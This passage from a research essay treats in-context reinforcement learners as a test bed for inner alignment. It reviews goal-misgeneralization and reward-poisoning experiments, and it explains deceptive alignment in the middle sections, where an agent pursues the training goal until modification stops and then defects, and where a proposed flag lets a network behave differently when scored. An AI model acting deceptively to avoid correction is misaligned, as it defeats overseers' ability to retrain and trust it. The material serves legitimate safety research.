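The result would still be a behavioural objective. A network with the fixed rule "go back to where a 1 appeared" would choose the pillar in both conditions without representing reward as a goal. A network might also have doors as its goal but give the shapes it sees less weight than the display, particularly if covers had hidden the shapes in 90% of its training mazes instead of half. Researchers would have to vary that proportion and repeat the training many times. For scale, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from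 over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each, to see how well the training predicts the goals that agents pursue there.

### Misleading companions and poisoned rewards

No published run of Hubinger's test on an in-context learner has come to light, though several experiments come close.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an experiment in which the reward shown to the agent stays accurate but another cue becomes misleading. The agent has to visit marked locations in an order that changes from task to task, and its observations include a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after it left. When a partner leads the agent to the wrong locations, the agent still follows and collects penalties, even though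 they appear in its observations.

So a network can see its reward throughout training and still not be guided by it. The result is weaker evidence that the agent had a built-in goal of following partners. Every partner in training was trustworthy, so the agent may never have learned how to respond to a penalty while a partner was present.

Other experiments corrupt the rewards shown in the context. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) attacked decision-pretrained transformers playing five-lever bandits. An attacker could change the displayed reward on 40% of the pulls, within a budget, and learned to minimize the transformer's true reward. They then trained a second version of the transformer alongside a population of attackers, using the corrupted rewards as input but the levers that were actually best as training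 labels.

Their measure is regret, the true reward lost over 500 pulls compared with always choosing the best lever. Lower is better.

| Player | Honest display | Random corruption | Attack designed for the ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Transformer trained against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 97.7 |

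As with the inverted levers, one would expect the attack to cause the ordinary transformer's losses whether the model pursued the displayed reward or used the display as evidence and had never had a reason to doubt it.

The transformer trained against attackers is more informative. Suppose a lever's true average reward is about 0.9, and the attacker subtracts 1.5 on 40% of its pulls. The average displayed reward falls to 0.3, below that of an untouched lever that averages 0.6. But the individual rewards cluster around 0.9 and −0.6, and no lever in these tasks has a true average below 0. A player who knows this can disregard the low cluster and choose the better lever. Sasnauskas and colleagues think their network does something similar, sampling from a "corrected" posterior that allows for tampering.

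Here the network treats displayed reward as evidence, at least in its behaviour. However, it learned to do so from labels identifying the lever that was actually best, so the experiment doesn't show how a learner without such labels would treat displayed reward. What it learned was also fairly specific. It did no better than the ordinary transformer against random corruption. Against attackers that adapted to its play, a version not trained against such attackers had a regret of 88.1, compared with 37.1 for a version that was.

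Training a transformer against attackers who corrupt its rewards also lowers its performance when the rewards are uncorrupted. In a small grid with two goals, worth 1 and 2, the ordinary transformer earned an average of 306.8 per episode with uncorrupted rewards and 143.5 under attack. The transformer trained against attackers earned about 267 in both cases.

Inverting or shuffling the rewards of a standard in-context learner would be a simpler experiment, but there seem to be no published examples for either algorithm distillation or decision-pretrained transformers. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced decision-pretrained transformers, changed the amount of noise in the rewards and replaced continuous payouts with wins and losses. The transformer still played well, but these changes alter the form of the reward without making it false.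 Fang and Rajan did set every reward in the record to zero, but they did it to see how their network's internal map would change. Without the reward information, the rewarded state was sometimes closer to the other states on that map.

### Altered rewards in language models

Experiments with language models have altered the rewards directly, and their results appear to conflict.

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave models queries to sort into categories. After each answer, they told the model in a sentence whether it was right. Its context included earlier episodes, each consisting of a query, the model's answer and the feedback. The accuracies below are for Llama 3.1 8B in the version where each prompt contained a random tenth of the stored episodes. It was tested on Banking77, which has banking queries in 77 categories, and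 CLINC150, which has more general queries in 150 categories.

| Feedback in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier episodes | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| True, successes only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| True, successes and failures | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| None | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |

Monea and colleagues conclude that reward drives the learning and that the gains without it are negligible. Their results support the first claim better than the second, since accuracy still rose by 11 points on Banking77 and 20 on CLINC150 when the feedback was inverted. In a simpler version that put all past episodes in the context, learning disappeared when they removed or inverted the feedback, but it was also poor with true feedback unless they left out the failed episodes.

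The best results, which come from using only successful episodes, depend partly on ordinary code. A program reads the reward and discards every failed episode, so the model can improve by imitating the rest. Its improvement therefore provides little evidence about whether the model itself seeks reward.

The inverted condition, which rewarded wrong answers, is more informative. With 77 categories, a model pursuing the displayed reward could get it nearly every time by choosing a wrong one. Llama's accuracy rose instead, which is hard to reconcile with pursuit of that reward. The prompt also gave the model another goal by telling it to answer correctly, and it presented earlier feedback as evidence to use for that purpose.

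Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found much less sensitivity to reward. Their models repeatedly attempted programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, and science tasks in a text-based simulation. The models improved by nearly the same amount over successive attempts when the researchers flipped the rewards, replaced them with random ones or removed them. On the programming problems, models given flipped rewards did slightly worse than models given true ones, but still much better than models given no record of earlier attempts.

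Another experiment tested six models on programming problems, with the same five earlier attempts in every condition. In 213 of the 360 model-problem pairs, the record of attempts did not improve performance. In 133, the record helped, but true rewards did no better than random or flipped ones. True rewards beat both in only 14. These counts probably exaggerate how insensitive the models are to reward, because ties count as no effect of reward, even when they occur because a model solves the problem under every condition.

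An experiment on Qwen-3.5-9B suggests that the model reads the reward but mostly imitates the attempts it is given. The researchers showed it ten attempts at a problem and measured how often it reproduced them.

| Condition | Reproduces the worst attempt | Reproduces the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
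| Reward of that attempt flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change caused by the reward is in the direction reinforcement learning would predict. Kwon and colleagues call the effect small, at most about 14% of the effect of showing an attempt at all. That figure compares changes in log-probability and is measured against the worst attempt. In the table, however, showing the best attempt adds 0.7 percentage points, and attaching its true reward adds another 1.2. Moving that attempt to the end of the record had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 13.2%.

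The two groups' results may differ because the models had different information besides the reward. A programming problem states what the program should do, so a capable model can identify the goal and often judge an attempt without its score. The categories in Monea and colleagues' tasks are less obvious, and feedback supplies information that the query doesn't. The programming problems therefore resemble the maze with visible shapes, while the classification tasks are closer to the maze with covers. In both, the models behaved more as if the reward were one clue among others than as if it were the goal. But weak imitation of the record would produce similar behavior, and Kwon and colleagues' experiments do not show whether the models fail to understand the reward or understand it and give it little weight. They tested no very large models and none trained specifically for in-context reinforcement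 learning.

The effect also depends on how the rewards are altered. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that language models did worse when every reward in the context was 0, but those zeros still carry information because they mark every attempt as a failure. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), which concerns models that predict people's choices, shows that replacing one past reward has a different effect from replacing all of them. Neither paper measures what happens when an agent keeps acting on altered rewards and its choices change which experiences it has next. Kwon and colleagues' tests with a fixed record also leave this out, but their tests with repeated attempts include it, as do Monea and colleagues' experiments.

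Researchers can also change what a model believes about reward without changing the numbers it sees. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models. The method instills these beliefs through further training, so it tests for reward-seeking in general rather than for goals read from the context.

### How far ahead the objective reaches

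An objective also covers some period of time, and training can fix that period even if the context supplies the rest of the objective. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. There is a 0.4 probability that lever B gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and otherwise it never gives any. One pull of B reveals which.

For a single pull, A is better, since it pays 0.5 and B pays 0.4 on average. With two pulls, taking A twice gives 1.0. Trying B first gives two wins with probability 0.4, and with probability 0.6 it gives nothing and then 0.5 from A:

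$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1.$$

So an outer loop with one pull per task should produce a network that takes A, and an outer loop with two pulls should produce a network that tries B first. If the second pull counts a fraction $\gamma$ as much as the first, starting with B is worth $0.4 + 0.7\gamma$ and starting with A is worth $0.5 + 0.5\gamma$, so B is the better start only when $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

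The two networks may read the same reward and differ only in how far ahead their choices take it into account. A network trained on single pulls would presumably keep choosing A if given 100 pulls, for a total reward of 50. Trying B first would yield 69.7 on average.

Exploration alone does not prove that an agent has a long horizon. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained agents with the discount factor between episodes set to zero, so training gave an action no credit for rewards in later episodes. On a bandit with three levers, the agents still explored, with no appreciable loss of performance. Their choices were random at first and became more predictable as they gained experience. When no lever looks better than the others, choosing at random sacrifices no expected reward and still produces information. In the example with A and B, by contrast, the first pull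 of B yields 0.1 less than a pull of A on average, so a learner that maximizes only immediate reward should not choose B.

Like the player who tries lever B, a deceptively aligned agent gives up something now for a larger gain later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose own objective is to reach corner B of a grid, while the base objective is to reach corner A. The agent plays five episodes, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B at once, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

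But the gain comes after the weight updates, so the first of Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions for deceptive alignment is that the mesa-optimizer's objective extends across those updates. A learner doesn't meet this condition just by planning over two pulls, or over ten episodes of one maze. RL²'s memory spans the episodes of one task, so an objective can extend across episodes without extending across updates.

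This kind of training doesn't rule out a longer horizon either. A network whose objective covered reward in all future tasks would act the same as one whose objective covered only the current task, as long as it couldn't affect the next one. Hubinger's 2019 list of experiments includes a test for this, in which the agent can act to raise its reward in the next episode. For an RL² network, the benefit would have to arrive in the next task. Suppose a third lever gives no reward now but adds 1 to the reward from every pull in the next task. A learner whose objective covers only the current task has no reason to pull it.

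The result would depend on how the outer loop selects networks. A commenter on Hubinger's proposals imagined a scheme that scrambles an agent's weights whenever the agent fails an episode and otherwise leaves them alone. If run for long enough, this scheme should produce an agent that secures its success in future episodes, even though each episode has a separate goal.

Hubinger and colleagues' other two conditions are that the mesa-optimizer can model the objective it is being selected for, and that it expects the threat of modification to end. A displayed reward makes the modelling easier because it shows the agent's score on the base objective at each step. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that programmers may want to limit a mesa-optimizer's access to this kind of information, but without the reward, the agent would need some other way to tell how well it is doing.

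## What the learner pursues when it is shown no reward

A learner that never sees its reward needs some other way to judge its results. In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike bases an "almost formal" definition of inner misalignment on this case. He starts from RL², where a network's memory lasts over several episodes of one task, and removes the reward from the network's input, leaving only observations. At the end of each task, a reward function that exists only during training calculates the discounted sum of rewards, and the outer loop uses this total to update the weights.

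To do well, the network has to learn which observations go with reward and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Leike describes this as learning a representation of the reward function, usually an implicit one that is hard to find or inspect. By his definition, the network is misaligned if this represented function doesn't match the desired reward function on a test-time task.

When the reward is hidden, the network's objective can't be a pointer to a reward number in its context, as it could be if the reward were shown. The network's standard for judging results has to come from training, unless the observations describe the goal, as written instructions would.

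*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the setting where a learner gets no reward at test time unsupervised meta-testing. It describes a method that replaces the missing reward with a learned advantage function, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. That method adapts by changing weights, so it isn't in-context learning, but its learned function serves the same purpose as Leike's. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also withholds reward at test time, in tasks where different force fields push the agent. The tasks differ in how the world responds to actions, which an agent can observe without any reward.

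### A bandit without payouts

Leike's toy example is a bandit whose arms (levers) return a list of numbers $o$ instead of a reward. The true reward is $f(o)$, which only the outer loop sees. Suppose that $o$ has two numbers and the true reward is the first, so $f(o) = o_1$. In training the two numbers are always equal, and the network has learned to score each arm by their average:

$$\hat f(o) = \tfrac{1}{2}(o_1 + o_2).$$

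An arm that shows (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.7 under both functions, so training gives no sign of a problem, but the two numbers differ at test time.

| Arm | Numbers shown | Learned score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.65 | 0.4 |

The learner picks Y and earns 0.4 per pull instead of 1. If each arm always shows the same numbers, a learner with ten pulls that tries each arm once and then stays with Y earns 4.6 in total, while pulling at random would earn 7.0 on average. The learner does worse than chance because it explores and settles on an arm just as it did in training. A visible reward would have given it the evidence to correct itself after two pulls, but here more pulls only repeat the same two pairs of numbers.

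A wrong function doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. If the network gives the first number a weight of $w$ and the second a weight of $1-w$, X scores $w$ and Y scores $0.9 - 0.5w$, so the network picks X whenever $w$ is above 0.6. A network with $w = 0.7$ is strictly misaligned under Leike's definition but chooses correctly here. How much the mismatch matters depends on the tasks the network is given.

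### Yellow stars and missed coins

The best empirical example Leike had seen is a maze experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). The experiment trained an agent on computer-generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching a yellow gem. At test time each maze contained a yellow star and a red gem, and the agent always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. In a later version, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

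Some of those visits could be accidents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested an agent in mazes containing a yellow line and an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. Accidents at that rate would not explain a preference of 89%.

The maze agent had no memory and chose each action from the current image alone, without seeing the reward, so it could not learn anything within a task. It did have a wrong stand-in for the reward, as Leike's definition requires, but its preference for yellow was fixed in the weights. Koch and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization.

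Koch and colleagues' experiments with the video game CoinRun complicate the idea that a network has one learned reward function. The agent runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the far right in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

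Koch and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The actor and the critic had learned different goals, both wrong. Someone who found the critic inside the agent and took it for the agent's objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

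*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports something similar for a network trained to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network often went to the corner instead. The paper describes the network as pursuing multiple goals, so the single function $\hat f$ in the bandit is probably too simple a description of what such networks learn.

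### Following a bad guide

The agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* that followed a misleading partner is much closer to an in-context learner. It came from the Cultural General Intelligence Team's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Following Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, the team gave it a recurrent memory and its own reward as an input, and kept its weights fixed at test time. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order.

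The agent learned within a task. Each task had two correct orders, one the reverse of the other, and a guide demonstrated one of them. Over 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the guide's direction.

The agent did far worse than a random policy when it had the misleading guide, in tests with five spheres and 100 random seeds. The original team had seen related failures. The agent kept following a guide that showed the right route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. It also continued alone on a wrong route that a guide had shown it before leaving.

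| Learner | Memory | Sees its reward | Learns within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's bandit player (hypothetical) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maze agent | No | No | No |
| Sphere agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly from a guide |

Neither experiment combines memory with a hidden reward, so neither is a full example of what Leike defines.

It also isn't clear that the sphere agent had the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that a model be capable of the intended task in the test setting, because otherwise the failure is a lack of capability. This agent could not solve the task without a guide. With five spheres, a random order is right one time in twelve, so an agent that hasn't learned to experiment is unlikely to find the right one when the guide is wrong. However, the agent could have avoided the penalties for wrong spheres by standing still, and it didn't.

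The team's training runs suggest why the penalties had so little influence. In a small, flat world with four spheres, an agent first learned to follow the guide, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order on its own by testing guesses. When the team made the world larger as the agent improved, the agent never reached the last stage, presumably because following the guide remained useful throughout.

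### Goals inferred from a prompt

Leike extends the definition to language models through few-shot prompts, which give a model some worked examples of a task before asking it to do the task. He treats the prompt as a new task together with a few episodes of it. If developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at following such prompts, the reward exists only in training. The model has to work out the goal from the examples, and it might plan competently towards a goal the user didn't have.

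His other example is a model trained to play new board games from written rules. At test time, people might describe a game in an unfamiliar way, perhaps in another language. The model could then misread the win condition and lose even if it plans well.

*Goal Misgeneralization* includes a small experiment of this kind with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten example dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of an expression's two unknown variables and then evaluated it. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher asked needless questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

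Gopher had no reward in its prompt and its weights were fixed, so the experiment fits the rewardless setting better than the maze does. But the researchers supplied the examples, rather than Gopher producing them through its own trial and error, and the experiment involved no reinforcement learning. A model that only continues the pattern "ask, then answer" would behave the same way without planning towards anything.

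### Shifts that the learner causes

In the bandit, someone else changed the tasks, but Leike points out that a policy can also change them itself. His board-game player might drive away some users with toxic language, and those who stay might prefer different games, with win conditions that the player misunderstands. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for such changes, with the example of a recommendation system that changes which users it serves. It also warns that a learner may behave as if it had no incentive to cause these shifts until a change in its training reveals one.

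A learner's own success can put it in situations it did not meet in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents in a grid world gained 1 reward for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. They could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around and learned to favour shields. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they did not make this mistake.

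### Retraining with a trusted reward

Leike thinks simple techniques can deal with the problem. If designers have a reward function they trust on the new tasks, they can retrain the network on those tasks. Inner alignment then reduces to problems that outer alignment has to solve anyway. The designers need a reliable way to evaluate the policy and a way to detect that the tasks have changed. Where mistakes could do serious harm, they also need safe exploration, so that the policy avoids dangerous situations until they have retrained it.

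There is good evidence that a small amount of the right training data helps a lot. Koch and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But in both cases the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position.

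The evaluation can fail in the same way as the network. If the bandit's designers retrain the network with a reward model, a second network that has learned to imitate human judgments of the original tasks, the reward model may also have learned the average, because the two numbers always agreed in those tasks. If so, it would give Y 0.65 and X 0.5, and retraining would reinforce the mistake. To fix this, people would have to judge new cases such as (1, 0). Leike recognises that designers need to update a reward model quickly, particularly when the policy is changing the tasks.

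Detection is hard because nearly everything in a generated maze or level is new, and only some of the novelty matters. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a CoinRun agent asked an expert for help when it was unusually unsure what to do. This always improved its results, but the agent rarely asked when it passed the coin in the middle of the level. It asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, after it had already missed the coin.

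A better detector might keep several reward functions that all fit the training data and request help when they rank the options differently, an approach that *Goal Misgeneralization* discusses. In the bandit, X is better if the reward is the first number and Y is better if it is the second, so the detector would find the conflict before the first bad choice. But a great many functions fit any training set, and a system that waits until they all give the same answer may hardly ever act.

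*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information and then pursued the coin. This is encouraging, but unlabelled levels can reveal only that the coin is no longer at the end of the level, not which of the two the designers wanted the agent to pursue. That preference has to come from somewhere else.

Retraining can also come too late to prevent damage. In another grid world from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. The agent learned continually, with a correct reward function and no resets. As it became competent, it usually cut down every tree, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

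The remedy also assumes that designers will see bad behaviour when they evaluate the network. A deceptively aligned network would behave well on the new tasks as long as it expected retraining, leaving no bad behaviour for the reward function to penalize.

### Whether the definition needs an optimizer

Leike introduces inner alignment as the alignment of learned optimizers, but his definition mentions only an implicitly represented reward function. If "implicitly represented" means that an observer could infer the function from the network's choices, then it is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, which even a bottle cap has. *Goal Misgeneralization* uses a similarly broad definition that requires neither search nor an internal goal. It applies the term "goal misgeneralization" to an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant when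 the picture contained a ruler.

Even this broad reading covers only generalization failures in which the system stays competent, whether or not it contains an optimizer. When the researchers turned the sphere agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place, and no goal would usefully describe its behavior.

The word "desired" widens the definition further. Suppose the designers wanted the first number but mistakenly programmed the outer loop to reward the second. A network that learned the second number perfectly would be inner misaligned under Leike's wording, but Hubinger and colleagues would call this an outer alignment failure. Leike probably doesn't intend this, since he assumes in his bandit example that the training reward is correct.

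A stricter reading would require the network to compute something like $\hat f$ and use it to choose. Researchers could test for this by changing the weights inside $\hat f$ from one half each to 1 and 0. If the network chooses by that score, this change should correct its choices in every bandit, including ones with more arms or longer tasks. A network that had learned many separate responses would have no single place to make the change. Retraining it on arms like X and Y might fix those cases and leave others wrong, so Leike's remedy should work best on the networks that most clearly have an objective.

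## In-context learners as a test bed for learned optimizers

With a suitable system, researchers could test whether retraining corrects a wrong objective or only patches a few responses. In-context learners are an obvious candidate because they can be small, trainable with little compute and easy to rerun. How well they suit this purpose depends on how closely they resemble the learned optimizers in safety arguments.

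### What a test bed needs

A good test bed would contain an optimizer that training produced without anyone building it in. Researchers could vary the optimizer's objective, measure the effect, and read its internals well enough to check conclusions drawn from its behaviour. The results would also have to apply to larger systems.

In-context learners only partly meet the requirement of containing an optimizer. Training produces a learner, but that learner may be very simple. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* is a forum post about the 2018 work of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick. In the discussion under it, one reader suggested that a network could choose the image that had given the most reward in the last ten steps, with an occasional random choice. Another replied that these networks learn to track the statistics that a Bayes-optimal player needs. The reply may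 well be right, but a network can track those statistics without searching over actions.

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger expected that some of his proposals might need an optimizer built into the network as a layer. This would guarantee a search to study, but one designed by programmers rather than learned. Bush and colleagues have since shown with a Sokoban agent that training alone can produce a search, though their agent doesn't learn from reward in its context. An ideal test bed would acquire its search through training alone and also learn from reward in its context.

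The objective is easier to work with, since researchers can display, hide or alter the reward and choose the training tasks. Small networks are also fairly easy to interpret, and interventions on their activations have already shown which information some of them use. It is much less clear whether the results carry over to larger systems, and the answer depends on the safety claim.

### The same learner with a different past

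Because the weights stay fixed and the context can be reset, researchers can give the same learner many different histories. *VLRLA* (2026) did this with a robot-control model that adapts over repeated attempts at tasks such as placing an empty cup. The model's success rate normally rose as its record of past attempts grew. When the researchers blanked the record, success stayed near zero. When they supplied the first episode's record again at every later step, success rose once and then stayed flat. The model therefore needed new experience to keep improving.

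Researchers also know the task distribution because they generate the tasks themselves, so they can say exactly which features of a test task are unfamiliar. This is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

For simple tasks, researchers can also calculate how well an ideal learner would do, which lets them distinguish a learner that is incompetent from one that is competent at the wrong thing. On the levers with an inverted display, for example, a good learner's displayed reward matches the ideal learner's, which shows that it has learned very well from misleading numbers. It might look broken if judged only by its true reward, which is lower than random play would earn.

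### Where the resemblance fails

Researchers built RL² and algorithm distillation to produce a learner, so the results can't show how often optimization appears when nobody intends it. These systems can still be used to test what objective a learner ends up with. They may also differ less than they seem to from the unintended optimizers in safety arguments. According to *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the DeepMind group was not trying to design a learning algorithm when it first noticed one inside a network, though it had given the network a memory and a series of related tasks.

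Researchers can also vary whether training asks for learning, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle. One version of the training scored each attempt at a game separately, while their own method, ORBIT, scored three attempts together. They then tested the models on mazes and on Mastermind, in which the player infers a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. These are the success rates on the third attempt:

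| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22% | 27% |
| Attempts scored separately | 45% | 21% |
| Three attempts scored together | 55% | 59% |

In Mastermind, the model trained on separate attempts did worse than the original model, so ordinary reinforcement learning did not reliably produce learning across attempts, at least in 100 training steps. The maze result is less clear-cut, because most of the extra exploration appeared with either kind of reinforcement learning. After a failed first attempt, the ORBIT model visited 4.69 new positions on average and the model trained on separate attempts visited 4.11, compared with 1.64 for the original. The large gain in Mastermind may also not extend to very different games, since Mastermind is fairly similar to Wordle.

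Another difference is that an in-context learner's objective often comes from its input. Safety arguments usually concern a goal that training has fixed in the weights and that persists in new situations. A learner that pursues the displayed reward is easier to redirect, since anyone who controls the display can change what it does. Experiments on such a learner therefore can't show how strongly a built-in goal resists correction. They can help researchers find out when training produces a built-in goal rather than a pointer to the displayed reward, which is the purpose of the side-channel test. Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the displayed reward, or passing it through a randomly initialized network, to see whether making the reward harder to read changes the result.

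Hiding the reward, as Leike does, makes the system more like those the safety arguments describe. The original difficulty returns if a language model's instructions state the goal. In the maze game, for example, the prompt told the model to reach the goal in the fewest turns, so its improvement is little evidence of any goal it learned in training.

Most of the tasks are also tiny. A network that chooses between two levers without searching is no evidence about systems that face trillions of possible action sequences, so small tasks can't settle whether capable systems search or how dangerous their searches would be. But small tasks are well suited to testing methods for finding objectives. If a method can't find an objective that researchers trained into a small network, it would be hard to trust on a large one. A method that succeeds on the small network still might not work on a larger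 one, which might represent its objective in a more complicated way.

Finally, deceptive alignment requires a system to know that it is being trained, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and most of these agents don't know this. A network that receives only its last pull and payout as input can't learn that it is being trained. Its good behaviour is therefore not evidence that a more knowledgeable system would be honest, nor are its failures evidence of deception. It can still show how a learner comes to pursue a proxy, such as the green lamp that always lit up on wins, because this failure doesn't require knowledge of training.

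Hubinger's list includes the questions of whether a system can model its own training process and whether a model can misbehave in unfamiliar situations without ever doing so in training. To study these questions on a small scale, researchers could supply a little of the missing knowledge by giving the network a flag that shows whether the outer loop will score the current task. The outer loop would never score tasks when the flag is off, so training would not directly determine what the network did in them. If the network pursued something else whenever the flag was off, it would have learned to behave differently when scored. That would be a useful model of one part of deception, although the network need not understand that scoring can change its weights.

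### Whether the results have to be surprising

In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike writes that the most important milestone for inner alignment research would be to demonstrate failures that surprise machine learning practitioners. He doubts that the failures he describes would greatly surprise people who have worked on meta-reinforcement learning. The inverted levers support his doubt, because anyone who knows how the network was trained would expect it to settle on the wrong lever.

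But surprise depends on the audience. The Botvinick post reports that the DeepMind researchers were surprised when a learner appeared in their network. A commenter called the same finding "extremely basic RL theory". Another pointed out that nearly all the researchers had already published on machine learning, so a lack of basic knowledge was unlikely to explain their surprise. It would be fairer to collect practitioners' predictions before an experiment and count how many are wrong.

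Leike's standard is good for deciding whether a demonstration teaches the field something new, but it is too strict for a test bed. A crash test shows which car design protects the driver, even though everyone expects the car to crumple. Similarly, a predictable failure can be useful for comparing remedies, because researchers know how to produce it whenever they need it.

### How much a context can teach

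A further objection is that in-context reinforcement learning is too limited to matter much. A learner can use only the experience that fits in its context, which is enough for Dark Room but perhaps not for a large environment with random outcomes. On this view, the abilities a model gains in context will be negligible compared with those it gains when training changes its weights.

Contexts have grown since algorithm distillation appeared in 2022, but so have the attempts they must hold. Lin, Zhu and colleagues' models could handle 32,768 tokens, which limited them to three attempts per game. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues allowed 75,776 tokens for past attempts. A single attempt could take up to 24,576 tokens, so the context could hold only three attempts of the maximum length, or more if they were shorter.

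Even so, Mirtaheri and colleagues found large gains. Their agents, built on the language model Qwen3.5-9B, worked through a series of related tasks in one environment, such as 22 bugs in the same code library. Some agents kept earlier attempts in their context. Others used reinforcement learning to update an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and some did both. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it. The table shows average success rates for the context method with the best overall result:

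| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Apps and files | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Learning in context therefore isn't negligible for an agent that does a few dozen related tasks. It added about 21 percentage points, compared with 8 from weight updates. But those weight updates were small and made during use. The experiment did not compare learning in context with the original training that taught the model to write code and follow instructions, so most of an agent's ability may still come from that training, as the objection claims.

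It is also unclear how much of the gain was reinforcement learning in context. In the method in the table, a program added only successful attempts to the context, so the agent could improve by imitating them, as in Monea and colleagues' experiments. Methods that also added failures still averaged 43.5% and 46.3%, though a program chose the highest-scoring attempt from each group of 16. The method in the table also stopped adding attempts once the context was full, and did about as well as one that kept replacing old successes with new ones. The agents seem to have benefited from a limited set of early attempts. This result doesn't answer the objection about large, random environments, in which a learner has to keep accumulating evidence.

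Agents could also learn bad habits from their context. On the database tasks, agents that learned only in context increasingly submitted answers without first running a query, and both their successes and their wrong submissions became more common. Adding weight updates restored the queries. Weight updates can therefore complement in-context learning by changing how well an agent uses its record. ORBIT is further evidence of this, because its weight training more than doubled success on the third attempt.

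Agents that learn both in context and through weight updates are less convenient as a test bed. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), agents update an adapter during an episode and normally discard it afterwards. To rerun such an agent from the middle of an episode, researchers would have to restore the adapter as well as the context.

A short record in an agent's context could determine what the agent uses its abilities for, even if all of them came from its weights. The context's share of the agent's ability may therefore not be the right measure for questions about goals.

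### An experiment with routes and prices

An experiment on the mesa-optimization reading should require the agent to learn from reward and give it something to plan. One way is to train a transformer by reinforcement learning on randomly generated mazes that contain up to four kinds of object. Each kind has a value between 0 and 1, which changes from task to task but stays the same for all ten episodes of a task. The agent sees the whole maze but learns an object's value only by reaching it, which also ends the episode. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05, and the walls and objects move between episodes.

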